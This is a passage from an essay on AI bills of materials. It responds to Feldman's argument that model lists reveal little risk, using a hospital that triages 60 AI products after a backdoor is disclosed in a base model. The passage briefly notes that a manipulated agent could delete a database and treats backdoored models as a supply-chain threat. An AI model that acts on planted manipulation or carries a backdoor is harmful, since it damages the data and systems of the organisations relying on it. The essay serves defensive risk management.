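Feldman (2025), in *Not All AI BOMs Are Created Equal*, argues that people can learn little about risk from even an accurate list of models. If an attacker manipulates a chatbot, it might only give an embarrassing answer, while an agent using the same model might delete a database, because the two have access to different tools and data. Feldman works for Pillar Security, which sells products for finding such details, but the point is sound. IST also accepts that an AI BOM can't fully capture what a system is doing at a given moment.

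The reply is that a list can still narrow the search. Suppose a hospital uses 60 products containing AI when researchers disclose a backdoor in a popular base model. The hospital compares the advisory with its suppliers' records:

| What the supplier's record shows | Products | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| The affected model or a descendant | 4 | Restrict the product and call the supplier |
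| Lineage unknown or withheld | 11 | Send the supplier questions |
| No record | 7 | Send the supplier questions |
| Complete lineage without the affected model | 38 | Check a few of the most critical products |

Assuming one supplier per product, the hospital has 22 suppliers to contact instead of 60, and it knows which four to call first. Some of the 38 clean records may be wrong, so it checks a few of them. Without the "unknown" and "withheld" entries, the 11 products in the second row would have looked as safe as those 38.

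The hospital may already have much of the information that Feldman finds missing. Its own staff decided which patient records each product could open and whether it could send messages outside the hospital. With that information, they can decide which of the four affected products to disconnect first without waiting for the suppliers to call back.
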